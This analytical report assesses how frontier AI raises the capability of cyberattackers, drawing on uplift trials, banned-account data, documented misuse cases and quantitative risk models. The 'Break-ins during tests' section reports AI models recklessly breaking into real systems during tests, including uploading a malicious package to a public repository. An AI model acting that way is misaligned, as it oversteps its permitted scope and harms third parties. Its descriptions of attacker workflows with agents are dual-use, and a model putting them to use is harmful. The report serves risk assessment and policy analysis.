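*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial, which RAND carried out for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three attack chains, and half of them could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as chatbots. Most differences between the groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical experience. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

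Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. The researchers think AI gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for the technical group, but these differences were not significant either. Each half of the trial had fewer than 80 people, divided further by skill, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. Half of the people with AI also had at least one request refused, which slowed them down.

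The models were out of date before RAND published the results. The same team later gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the trial had struggled with the harder challenges for up to eight hours. The researchers gave the agent simple instructions with no real technical content and stepped in only when a program froze.

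Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. This is plausible, but they didn't test it with novices. The researchers could recognize a successful attack and tell when a program had frozen, which a novice might not be able to do. Still, for challenges like these, the agent supplied nearly all the skill that people using chatbots had lacked a year earlier.

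Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, tested people with a more recent agent, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They matched 40 participants in pairs by their experience of penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission) and randomly gave one member of each pair the agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network. The researchers also tested the agent by itself.

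| | People without AI | People with AI | The agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 27 | 66 | 76 |
| Average number of security findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Tried to attack systems outside the permitted area | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

All 40 participants broke into the outer part of the network, and the advantage of AI was in moving further. The agent alone scored high but never got beyond the outer part. It seems to have supplied speed and breadth, while people chose where to go next. This evidence is limited because the researchers describe only one run of the agent alone, and a stronger model might not have needed human help.

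Using the AI took a lot of human attention. The 20 people with AI intervened 1,131 times, an average of once every eight or nine minutes each. Almost a third of the interventions came while they were extending an attack after the first break-in, more than at any other stage. In a separate survey by the same researchers, 87% of penetration testers who use AI said they still have to intervene.

Skill still mattered. The highest individual score, 158, went to someone working without AI, while the best score with AI was 135. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a similar pattern in a 72-hour hacking contest. About 73% of 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams, and the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. But the teams chose whether to use AI, so those with agents may have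 been more committed from the start.

People working with AI made 505 attempts to attack systems outside the permitted area, compared with 8 by people working without it. Four people accounted for most of the 505, but the behavior was widespread. It matters beyond professional discipline because criminals, who have no permitted area, are also more likely to set off alarms if their agents probe machines at random.

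### Which inputs became cheap, and which are missing

In tests, AI has cheaply produced exploit code wherever a patch or description exists, even for some of the best-protected software. It has also worked cheaply through poorly defended networks and given beginners much of the basic skill they lack. Help with moving through networks could matter more to an ordinary criminal group than help with exploits. Suppose that the crew in the earlier ransom example spends 40 of its 90 non-exploit hours per victim moving through the network. If AI takes over those hours as well as the exploit work, each victim requires only 50 hours of human work and the crew can attack 40 victims a year, compared with 22 if AI takes over only the exploit work.

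The crew would still need those 50 hours to choose firms, sort stolen files and negotiate. None of these tests measures that work, and they also don't cover recruiting trustworthy people, laundering a ransom or avoiding arrest. The testers supply a target they know is vulnerable, while a real attacker may spend days on a system with no usable flaw.

Unlike a model in a test, real attackers can give up on one target and try another. Suppose a foothold in a company costs $700, roughly the price Verizon reports for an ordinary account, and an AI run costs $500. At the 12% success rate calculated above for a watched network, each takeover costs about $10,000. With a median ransom of almost $140,000, a crew could fail most of the time and still profit, even if only a third of victims paid. An intelligence service that wants one ministry's mail can't spread its failures over hundreds of targets,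 and a single detected attempt may put the ministry on guard.

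## How real attackers have used AI

Real attackers have to find their own targets, whereas laboratory tests give the AI system a suitable one. Records of misuse show what these attackers ask AI for and sometimes what they achieve. AI developers can see the requests but usually not the results, while security firms see the break-ins but often have to infer what AI contributed.

### What banned users asked for

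The most detailed data on requests come from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned from Claude for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts. The researchers chose those whose activity they could describe in enough detail to classify, so the 832 are neither all the banned accounts nor a random sample of them.

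They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations. Some of the categories overlap.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Building capabilities, mainly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
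| Weakening the victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

The 69% figure is weak evidence about demand for exploits, because the people behind 560 of the 574 accounts in that group wanted malware, which attackers often run after getting in some other way.

Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, although help moving through networks could save a ransomware crew more time than help with exploits. One possible reason is that intruders can already move around using the victim's own remote-access programs. Anthropic may also have banned many users before they got that far. The data end in March 2026, just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to take over AISI's simulated company network.

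### Risk scores and skill

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three parts: the threat the user poses, Claude's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. Because the parts are added, a user who built working malware but had no known victim can still score highly, whereas multiplying them would have given that user a zero. The researchers say the scores measure how concerning a case is, not whether an attack will succeed.

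The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) presents this increase as a sign that AI is making attackers more dangerous.

However, the accounts' methods changed much less than their scores. The median account used Claude for 16 methods in both halves of the year. Use of Claude to look for accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, and use to automate data theft rose by 6.2%, while use for building capabilities fell by 12% and for phishing by 8.6%. If many accounts scored just below medium, a modest change like this could have moved many of them from low to medium. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

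The users' technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of their score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. Anthropic also reports that the least skilled users applied Claude to about 16 methods on average, and the most skilled to about 20. The company concludes that AI now performs technical work that used to require an expert.

That is plausible, but the correlation would also be weak if skilled attackers asked for less help because they could do the work themselves. The score also covers what people attempted with Claude, and an unskilled user can ask for something dangerous without being able to use it.

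### The same accounts in Verizon's report

Verizon's breach report includes an analysis of 793 accounts from the same Anthropic project. Those data covered 11 months, and Anthropic added a twelfth for its own report. Because the two reports use largely the same data, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Verizon examined whether AI was helping attackers do unusual things. For each method AI helped with, it counted the malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue that already use that method. The median observation involved a method used by 55 of them. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved a method with one known example or none.

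Most of these users were therefore using AI for well-known kinds of activity. Some of them could still have had new exploits, because the measure can't detect those. An attack on a web server through a flaw that nobody else knows about would count as a common method, because thousands of attackers break into web servers. A completely new method would have no entry in the catalogue.

Verizon also reports that less than 1% of the 793 accounts were rated high or critical risk, so the rest were low or medium. If Anthropic used the same ratings in its later report, almost all of the rise from 33% to 56% came from accounts moving from low to medium. Even if all 39 additional accounts had been high-risk, accounts rated high or critical would have made up less than 6% of the total.

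When accounts asked AI for help getting into a network, 44% of the methods involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting flaws. Phishing's share of breaches has barely changed in recent years. Verizon suggests that AI may be improving the wording of phishing messages without making them more successful against organisations. Exploitation's share of breaches did rise, but some of the help attackers sought with it was as simple as translating an existing tool into another programming language.

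### Cases compared by what AI supplied

Investigations of individual attacks give a better idea of what attackers were missing.

| Case | Way in | What AI supplied | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, disclosed November 2025 | Ordinary open-source hacking tools | Most of the hands-on work | Break-ins at government and infrastructure targets in several countries |
| FortiGate campaign, January to February 2026 | Weak passwords | Plans and code | Access to more than 600 devices |
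| Criminal zero-day, disclosed May 2026 | An undisclosed flaw plus valid passwords | The exploit | Possibly no victims |
| Cloud intrusion, disclosed September 2026 | An earlier break-in | A system to collect passwords | Thousands of credentials stolen |
| Automated exploitation, disclosed November 2026 | Flaws revealed by patches | Exploits and the attacks that used them | Attacks aimed at French websites |

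Guru and colleagues gave one example of the maximum score of 100, the 2025 espionage campaign. The group behind it, which Anthropic describes as state-sponsored, connected Claude Code to open-source tools made for penetration testers. Claude then ran the tools, exploited flaws, stole passwords and decided what to do next. People stepped in only at a few key moments.

Guru and colleagues attribute this group's success to the software it built around Claude, which let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another. Access to tools can't explain why the group stood out, because other attackers could have downloaded the same ones. The variety of its methods can't explain it either, since the group used 30 and several low-risk accounts used more. The main benefit was probably the working hours it saved, although the group also needed people who could build such a system and choose targets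 worth spying on.

### An attacker who could not make exploits work

Amazon has confirmed a case at the other end of the skill range. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, this attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, or about 16 a day. Some organisations owned several of these firewalls.

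The attacker got in through FortiGate administrators' login pages that the owners had left open to the internet, with common passwords and no two-factor authentication, and did not exploit any flaw in the software. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to produce attack plans and a large set of custom programs. AWS writes that so many custom tools would normally suggest a well-resourced development team.

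Inside some networks, the attacker copied the entire password database and targeted the backup servers, as ransomware crews often do before they encrypt files. AWS does not report any ransom, so the figure of 600 devices measures break-ins rather than completed extortion.

The attacker tried to exploit known flaws after getting in, but mostly failed. Some targets were already patched, and some exploits did not fit the version of the software in use. The attacker knew about the flaws but often lacked working code, and AWS found that the attacker could not prepare custom exploits or repair ones that failed.

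Better exploits might therefore have taken the attacker deeper into well-protected networks. But they would probably have added few victims, because the attacker left hard targets for easier ones. AI made that strategy easier by letting one small group try many more targets. Today's agents can write and repair exploits themselves, so they might also have removed some of the obstacles that stopped this attacker in February.

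AWS could describe all this because the attacker had left plans, victims' data and source code unprotected on a public server. A more careful attacker could use AI in the same way without anyone finding out, so published cases probably make AI-assisted attackers look less competent than they are.

### A zero-day that still needed a password

In May 2026, Google disclosed the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, meaning one for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. According to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), several criminals were working together on a mass attack. Their exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computer systems.

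Google has high confidence that AI helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The code had a textbook style, many explanatory comments and a severity score that the model apparently made up. These features are good evidence that AI wrote the code, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google also argues that the flaw came from a programmer's mistaken assumption about whom to trust, a kind of mistake that language models are good at noticing and traditional scanning programs tend to miss.

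The exploit required a valid username and password. It would have made stolen passwords more valuable by opening accounts that the second login check protected. A criminal with thousands of stolen passwords and no way past that check could have gained a great deal from the exploit.

The attack may never have succeeded. Google alerted the software's maker and writes that this may have prevented the exploit's use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the attackers' own errors probably interfered too. Like the FortiGate attacker, these criminals had help from AI but seem to have struggled to use what it produced.

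Some state groups are also using AI to get more exploits. Google observed the North Korean group APT45 sending thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and test proofs of concept. Google believes the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. A group linked to China asked Google's model Gemini to help find flaws in TP-Link router software. These efforts also suggest that some well-resourced attackers want more exploits, but asking AI to help find a flaw is only an early step towards a successful attack.

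### From patch to attack without a person

The case most relevant to disclosure became public on 16 November 2026. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google calls exploit_agent. The system continuously compares widely used software before and after a patch, works out which flaw the patch fixes, writes an exploit and uses it. Google believes it carried out the first attack with no person involved at any stage.

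Google had already suggested that AI might be helping attackers exploit n-days. This case is direct evidence that at least one group uses it that way. Researchers who withhold their exploits would do little to slow such a group, though they can still slow attackers without such a system.

It is less clear how much extra harm the system caused. The stolen data that Google found came from French websites in media, entertainment and education, but Otto gives no number of victims. The attackers also had a program that deleted rival attackers' web shells, which are small programs that give an intruder control of a web server. Such a program is useful only if rivals are breaking into the same servers, so some of the victims would have suffered a break-in anyway, as in Florêncio and Herley's description of criminals competing for the same accounts.

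The system also left many traces, so it may do worse against organisations that watch their networks closely. Not everyone who asks AI for a working exploit gets one. On 21 October, the makers of PHP, a programming language used on many websites, patched two flaws, and hundreds of supposed exploits for them appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written many of them.

Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, twice the monthly average from earlier in the year. This is consistent with AI helping attackers find unknown flaws, but August may have been unusual, and the count doesn't separate flaws found by AI from those found by people.

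### Faster work after the break-in

In several other recent cases, attackers used AI after breaking in. One attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used an AI coding chatbot to build a group of cooperating agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that the agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours, fixing technical problems without human help. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* adds that the six hours included planning and building the system.

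Microsoft investigated an intrusion at an internet provider in which attackers reached subscriber records and installed web shells on three servers within 13 minutes. It linked the attack to software called CyberStrikeAI (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026). The security company TrendAI had earlier linked the same software, which runs 44 AI agents, to attacks on targets in Japan (The Hacker News, *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets*, 2026).

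This speed matters most when a security team is monitoring the network. If the team needs an hour to investigate an alarm, it may stop an intruder who takes a day to reach the important servers, but not one who takes 13 minutes. In the earlier chain of probabilities, AI would then raise the chance of getting past detection, even if it didn't make entry easier.

There are also early signs that attackers are using AI to turn access into money, a step the laboratory tests left out. India's cyber response agency, CERT-In, warned that AI-assisted attackers were abusing trusted business procedures to trigger unauthorised payments at financial and technology companies, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). If AI can do this work reliably, it relieves a shortage that cheaper exploits do not.

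### What the count of cases leaves out

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which someone has stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. Of these, 27 are from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out some of the attack itself in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases (16%) and 79 of the 2026 cases (45%). It ran 25 of the 289 attacks on its own.

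The tracker counts published reports, which can increase just because more people are looking. It lists 146 of its 289 cases as confirmed. In most of the others, a credible security firm has inferred the use of AI from clues such as the style of the code. Only 57 of the 289 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers.

The true number is probably much higher. The 177 cases from 2026 are less than 1% of the breaches that Verizon collects in a year, yet Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told ITPro that we can now assume all attackers use AI in some way. If he is right, we learn little from knowing that an attack involved AI. An attacker who used a chatbot to correct the spelling in a ransom note would count as an AI user, but would have attacked without it.

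Successful attacks are also easier to notice than failures. Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. The true success rate may be lower than 80%, because organisations investigate break-ins thoroughly, while a failed attempt by an AI agent may look like any other failed attempt in a server's logs.

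AI developers see only misuse of their own products. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer will not appear in Anthropic's data, and careful attackers may be the most likely to do this. Developers also have a stake in how they describe what they find. Reporting dangerous misuse can show that a company's models are powerful and its investigators vigilant, but it can also embarrass the company and invite regulation. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have a further interest because they sell security services as well as AI. The most credible details are therefore those that benefit the publisher little, such as Google's finding that the AI-built zero-day exploit needed a valid password.

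### Break-ins during tests

In 2026, several AI models broke into real systems during tests, with no criminal involved. Developers can examine records of what their own models did, which avoids part of the detection problem. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents, and it had disclosed a fourth by 9 September.

The models got out because the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but the models were connected to the internet. The company judged that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

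In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where programmers download code for their own projects. This kind of attack relies on people trusting shared code, so it can work even if the victim's own programs have no flaws.

Other companies had similar incidents. An Otto article mentions an OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, that summer, apparently without a specific target. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

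These incidents show that AI models can break into some real systems as well as simulated ones. The configuration mistake explains how Claude reached outside systems, but not how it got past their defences. A model can get into a company's systems by guessing a weak password or by finding a new flaw, and only the second would be evidence that the break-in depended on AI's ability to write exploits.

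## Estimating how much AI adds to attacks

Tests show what AI systems can do, and misuse cases show what some attackers have done with them. Neither shows how many more attacks will succeed because of AI, or how much more harm attacks will do. Risk models are meant to estimate this by dividing an attack into parts, assigning each part a number with and without AI, and multiplying the numbers.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine such models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Each describes one kind of attacker, target and method.

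| Attacker's level | Attacks modelled |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing a small firm, then altering an invoice |
| OC2 | Stealing data with bought passwords; stealing passwords to sell |
| OC3 | Taking a website offline; ransomware against a small firm; ransomware against a large firm |
| OC4 | Sabotaging a small infrastructure site; sabotaging a large one |
| OC5 | Spying with malware that keeps changing its form |

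Only the two ransomware models specify an exploit as the way attackers get in. The researchers mostly left the entry method unspecified for OC4 and OC5 because these methods vary widely and are often unknown.

### A ransomware attack in numbers

Every model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Murray and colleagues assume that, without AI, 10 groups each make 200 ransomware attempts a year against small firms. Each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. This gives roughly 13 successful attacks per group a year and about $102 million in total annual losses.

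The 6.4% is the product of the chances of success at eleven steps. For each step, the last column below shows how much the overall chance would rise if AI made that step alone succeed every time.

| Step | Chance without AI | Gain if it always succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | 100% | None |
| Obtaining exploits and other tools | 100% | None |
| Getting in with an exploit | 60% | 1.67 times |
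| Running malicious code | 50% | 2 times |
| Gaining greater privileges | 70% | 1.43 times |
| Mapping the network | 85% | 1.18 times |
| Moving between machines | 65% | 1.54 times |
| Collecting files | 90% | 1.11 times |
| Controlling the malware remotely | 90% | 1.11 times |
| Copying files out | 85% | 1.18 times |
| Encrypting files and blocking recovery | 80% | 1.25 times |

In their model, Murray and colleagues therefore assume that a shortage of exploits never stops these crews. They reason that a crew can buy or download code for known flaws, and that a defender can't prevent this. The assumption is plausible for a gang that chooses victims to suit its exploits, but it would be a poor one for a spyware vendor that has to get into a particular model of phone.

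Better exploits can still help at the third step, but the size of the gain depends on how often exploits already work there. The 60% figure applies to firms where the crew has already found a vulnerable program, and the researchers found no data on the success rate in such cases. They put the true figure between 25% and 90%. A perfect exploit would quadruple the number of successful attacks if the rate is 25%, but add only 11% if it is 90%.

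The model also doesn't let a crew whose exploit fails try another way in, such as a stolen password, so it may overstate how much these crews depend on exploits.

### From test scores to estimates

To account for AI, Murray and colleagues linked each factor to one of two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws that a model must find, exploit or patch.

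Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited then estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task and all easier ones. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. After discussing their reasons in an online workshop, they estimated everything again. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to make 50 such estimates for a single model.

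This took so long that the human experts covered only ransomware against small firms. For the other eight models, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five invented experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. A simulation then drew numbers from all these ranges thousands of times to produce a range for the yearly harm.

The researchers also ran the AI estimators on the ransomware model to compare them with human experts. On average, the AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In some comparisons, the increase in total harm based on the experts' estimates was more than ten times the increase based on the AI's.

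With the best AI of October 2025, the AI estimators put the yearly harm from this kind of ransomware at between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, a roughly 200-fold range. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

The choice of benchmarks affects the results too. The researchers tied the number of attackers to BountyBench and the chance that a victim pays to Cybench. They chose Cybench because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well attackers could encrypt files, but they acknowledge that neither benchmark fits the payment step well. Because of these choices, an AI system that improved only at exploiting flaws could attract new criminals in the model, while one that improved only at negotiating ransoms would make no difference. We therefore can't use this model to determine whether exploits or other skills limit attacks.

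### Why uplift did not follow skill

Murray and colleagues measure what they call efficacy uplift as a ratio:

efficacy uplift = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success without AI

An attacker whose chance of success rises from 6.4% to 12.8% has an uplift of 2. AI as of October 2025 raised the chance of success in seven of the nine models. The researchers found no strong link between the size of the increase and the attacker's level.

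This seems to conflict with the common expectation that novices will gain most, but the researchers' choice of scenarios may explain it. They left out attacks they considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, so each attacker in the models is matched with targets it can already handle. This excludes the cases in which a low-skilled attacker would benefit most, such as an amateur who can't attack a power station today but could with AI. That gain can't be expressed as a ratio because the baseline is zero.

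The scenarios also differ in more than skill. OC1 and OC5 have one scenario each, and comparing an invoice fraud with an espionage campaign doesn't separate the effects of the attacker, the target and the method.

In the OC5 model, AI appears to make spies less effective. The AI estimators reasoned that AI tools of the time might mislead skilled operators or get in their way. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which introduced another distortion because a narrower range can lower an average by itself. If the most likely number of attackers is 10 but it could be as high as 60, the average is well above 10. An estimator who answers "10, give or take 2" lowers the average without changing the most likely number.

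The finding is therefore weak evidence that AI helps attackers at all skill levels equally. It also covers only the chance that an attack succeeds. The number of attacks grew most in the OC1 phishing and OC2 data-theft models, so skill may still affect how many people start attacking.

Attempts per attacker were not the main source of growth in any of the nine models. The AI estimators predicted that the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would hold attackers back. This is one of the less reliable results, because the AI estimates of quantities were much lower than the human experts'. The FortiGate campaign, in which a very small team used AI to try many more targets, is also evidence against it.

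### Google DeepMind's search for costly steps

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate changes in the cost of attacks instead of the harm. They began with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, collected by Google's threat analysts, and combined these with records of ordinary break-ins. From this material they chose seven typical kinds of attack:

- phishing;
- malware, including ransomware;
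- denial of service, which takes a website offline;
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications;
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database;
- zero-day attacks;
- cross-site scripting, which plants code in a web page that other people visit.

They favoured attacks that are common, cause serious damage and could benefit from AI. The last criterion makes sense when looking for danger, but because of it, the average effect of AI on these seven attacks would overstate its effect on cyberattacks in general. Murray and colleagues started from the same list and changed it because some items, such as phishing, are only one step of an attack.

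Next, Rodriguez and colleagues used Mandiant's timelines of past break-ins and experts' estimates to find which steps in each kind of attack take the most resources. Their method then calls for testing whether an AI system makes those steps faster, more reliable or less dependent on expertise. They compare the result to an inflation index, which tracks the price of a fixed basket of goods. As with the ransom crew's hours, a large saving on a step that takes few resources can matter less than a modest saving on one that takes many.

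A known weakness of a fixed basket is that it doesn't account for people buying more of whatever becomes cheap. If exploits become almost free, attackers may use them instead of stolen passwords, and the old basket would no longer match what they do. The number of attacks also depends on more than cost. A gang that limits its attacks for fear of the police may not attack more often if each attack costs a little less.

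Rodriguez and colleagues ran their tests on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges and one of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale, rather than giving them breakthrough abilities. That conclusion is out of date for exploit development, because Mythos Preview has fully exploited 18 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. They also argued that evaluators concentrate on exploiting flaws and neglect other steps, such as evading detection. That criticism has held up better, since evasion was later the most common use of Claude among accounts that Anthropic banned.

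### What developers count as dangerous

AI developers publish safety policies that describe which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development.

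OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines cyber risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks. For example, a model could make it significantly easier for malicious people to start attacking, or make their attacks significantly more damaging. The first example mainly concerns skill and the second scale. Under this definition, an exploit matters if it lets more people attack or do more damage.

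The High level is narrower. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that this level requires AI to automate the work, although AI might give human hackers a massive boost before it can do that. The objection is a good one, because if AI let a ransom crew work twice as fast, the crew could attack twice as many firms with people still directing every step.

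In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models would probably reach the High level. It linked the growing risk to models' ability to work for longer without help, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, it was rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face during a test. No customer was involved, so monitoring customers could not have prevented the break-in. The case therefore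 supports requiring safeguards during development.

Anthropic has no comparable threshold. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Offensive cyber capability is not among the policy's four threat models and has no formal rating, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that name. The commentary still describes cyber capability as the largest cause of changes in the company's report. Anthropic can act without a threshold, as it did when it limited early access to Mythos Preview, but outsiders have no stated limit to judge its decisions against.

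AI developers often set vague limits on risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Every developer scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. If AI raised a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3%, nobody could tell from such wording whether a barrier had fallen "significantly".

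### The same improvement for different attackers

A simple example shows why an estimate should specify the attacker. Suppose a novice has a 0.2 chance of getting into a network and, once inside, a 0.05 chance of completing the operation. A state team has a 0.8 chance of each. AI raises the novice's chances to 0.6 and 0.5. In the table, AI makes both steps certain for the state team, which is a generous assumption.

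| Attacker | Without AI | Better entry only | Better completion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% | 0.6 × 0.05 = 3% | 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% |
| State team | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 1 × 0.8 = 80% | 0.8 × 1 = 80% | 1 × 1 = 100% |

The novice becomes three times as successful with better entry, ten times as successful with better completion and thirty times as successful with both. Even perfect AI couldn't raise the state team's success rate by more than 56%, because the team already succeeds most of the time. AI that could only bring an attacker to the novice's new level would not help the state team.

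These results depend on the starting values. A state team that attacks a ministry with fully patched systems might have a 0.05 chance of entry and a 0.8 chance of completing the operation once inside. An exploit that raised the chance of entry to 0.5 would make the team ten times as likely to succeed. The same team's gain can therefore range from very little to a great deal, depending on the target.

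AI can also change the number of attempts. Suppose the novice makes 10 a year and the state team makes 5.

| Attacker | Successes a year without AI | With AI, same number of attempts | With AI, ten times as many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1 | 3 | 30 |
| State team | 3.2 | 5 | 50 |

The state team gains far more from extra attempts than from a better chance of success, but only if it has 50 targets worth attacking and enough analysts to use what it steals. Similarly, the novice makes money from thirty successful break-ins only if he can find something to sell or persuade victims to pay.

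Multiplying attempts by success rates leaves out such limits on capacity. In the ransomware model, doubling the success rate gives each group about 26 successes a year instead of 13. If a group, like the one in the Docklane example, can negotiate with only 12 victims, the extra break-ins bring in no ransoms, but the victims of those break-ins still have to repair their systems.

A large ratio can also come with little added harm. Suppose a novice's success costs the victim $20,000 and a state team's costs $50 million. With the same number of attempts as before, AI gives the novice 2.9 more successes a year, which adds $58,000 in harm. It gives the state team 1.8 more, which adds $90 million. More than 1,500 such novices would have to use AI to add as much harm as one state team.

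### Organisations that patch slowly

An attack's chance of success also depends on the victim. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

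Murphy and Stone argue that most of these organisations have escaped serious attacks because there are too few skilled attackers to reach them all, and because some attackers fear arrest. Their main evidence is that vulnerable companies far outnumber trained attackers. This doesn't quite prove their point, since many of these companies may not be worth attacking, as Florêncio and Herley argued about people with weak passwords. But under either explanation, making attacks easier puts more of these companies at risk.

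Suppose a small clinic could pay a ransom of $20,000, and 30% of such victims pay. With the 6.4% chance of success from the ransomware model, an attempt earns on average:

0.064 × 0.3 × $20,000 = $384

In this example, the cost of labour protects the clinic. If an attempt takes $1,000 worth of labour, the crew leaves the clinic alone. An exploit that always worked would raise the average return to about $640, which is still too little. If AI cut the cost of labour to $100, the clinic would become a profitable target even with the old exploits.

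A large company can be a trailing-edge organisation too. In March 2017, the makers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building websites, announced a serious flaw. The credit agency Equifax patched its systems within days but missed one old web application. Attackers got in on 13 May and took records on about 148 million Americans before the company noticed them at the end of July. An audit years earlier had warned Equifax that it needed an accurate inventory of its systems and automatic patching.

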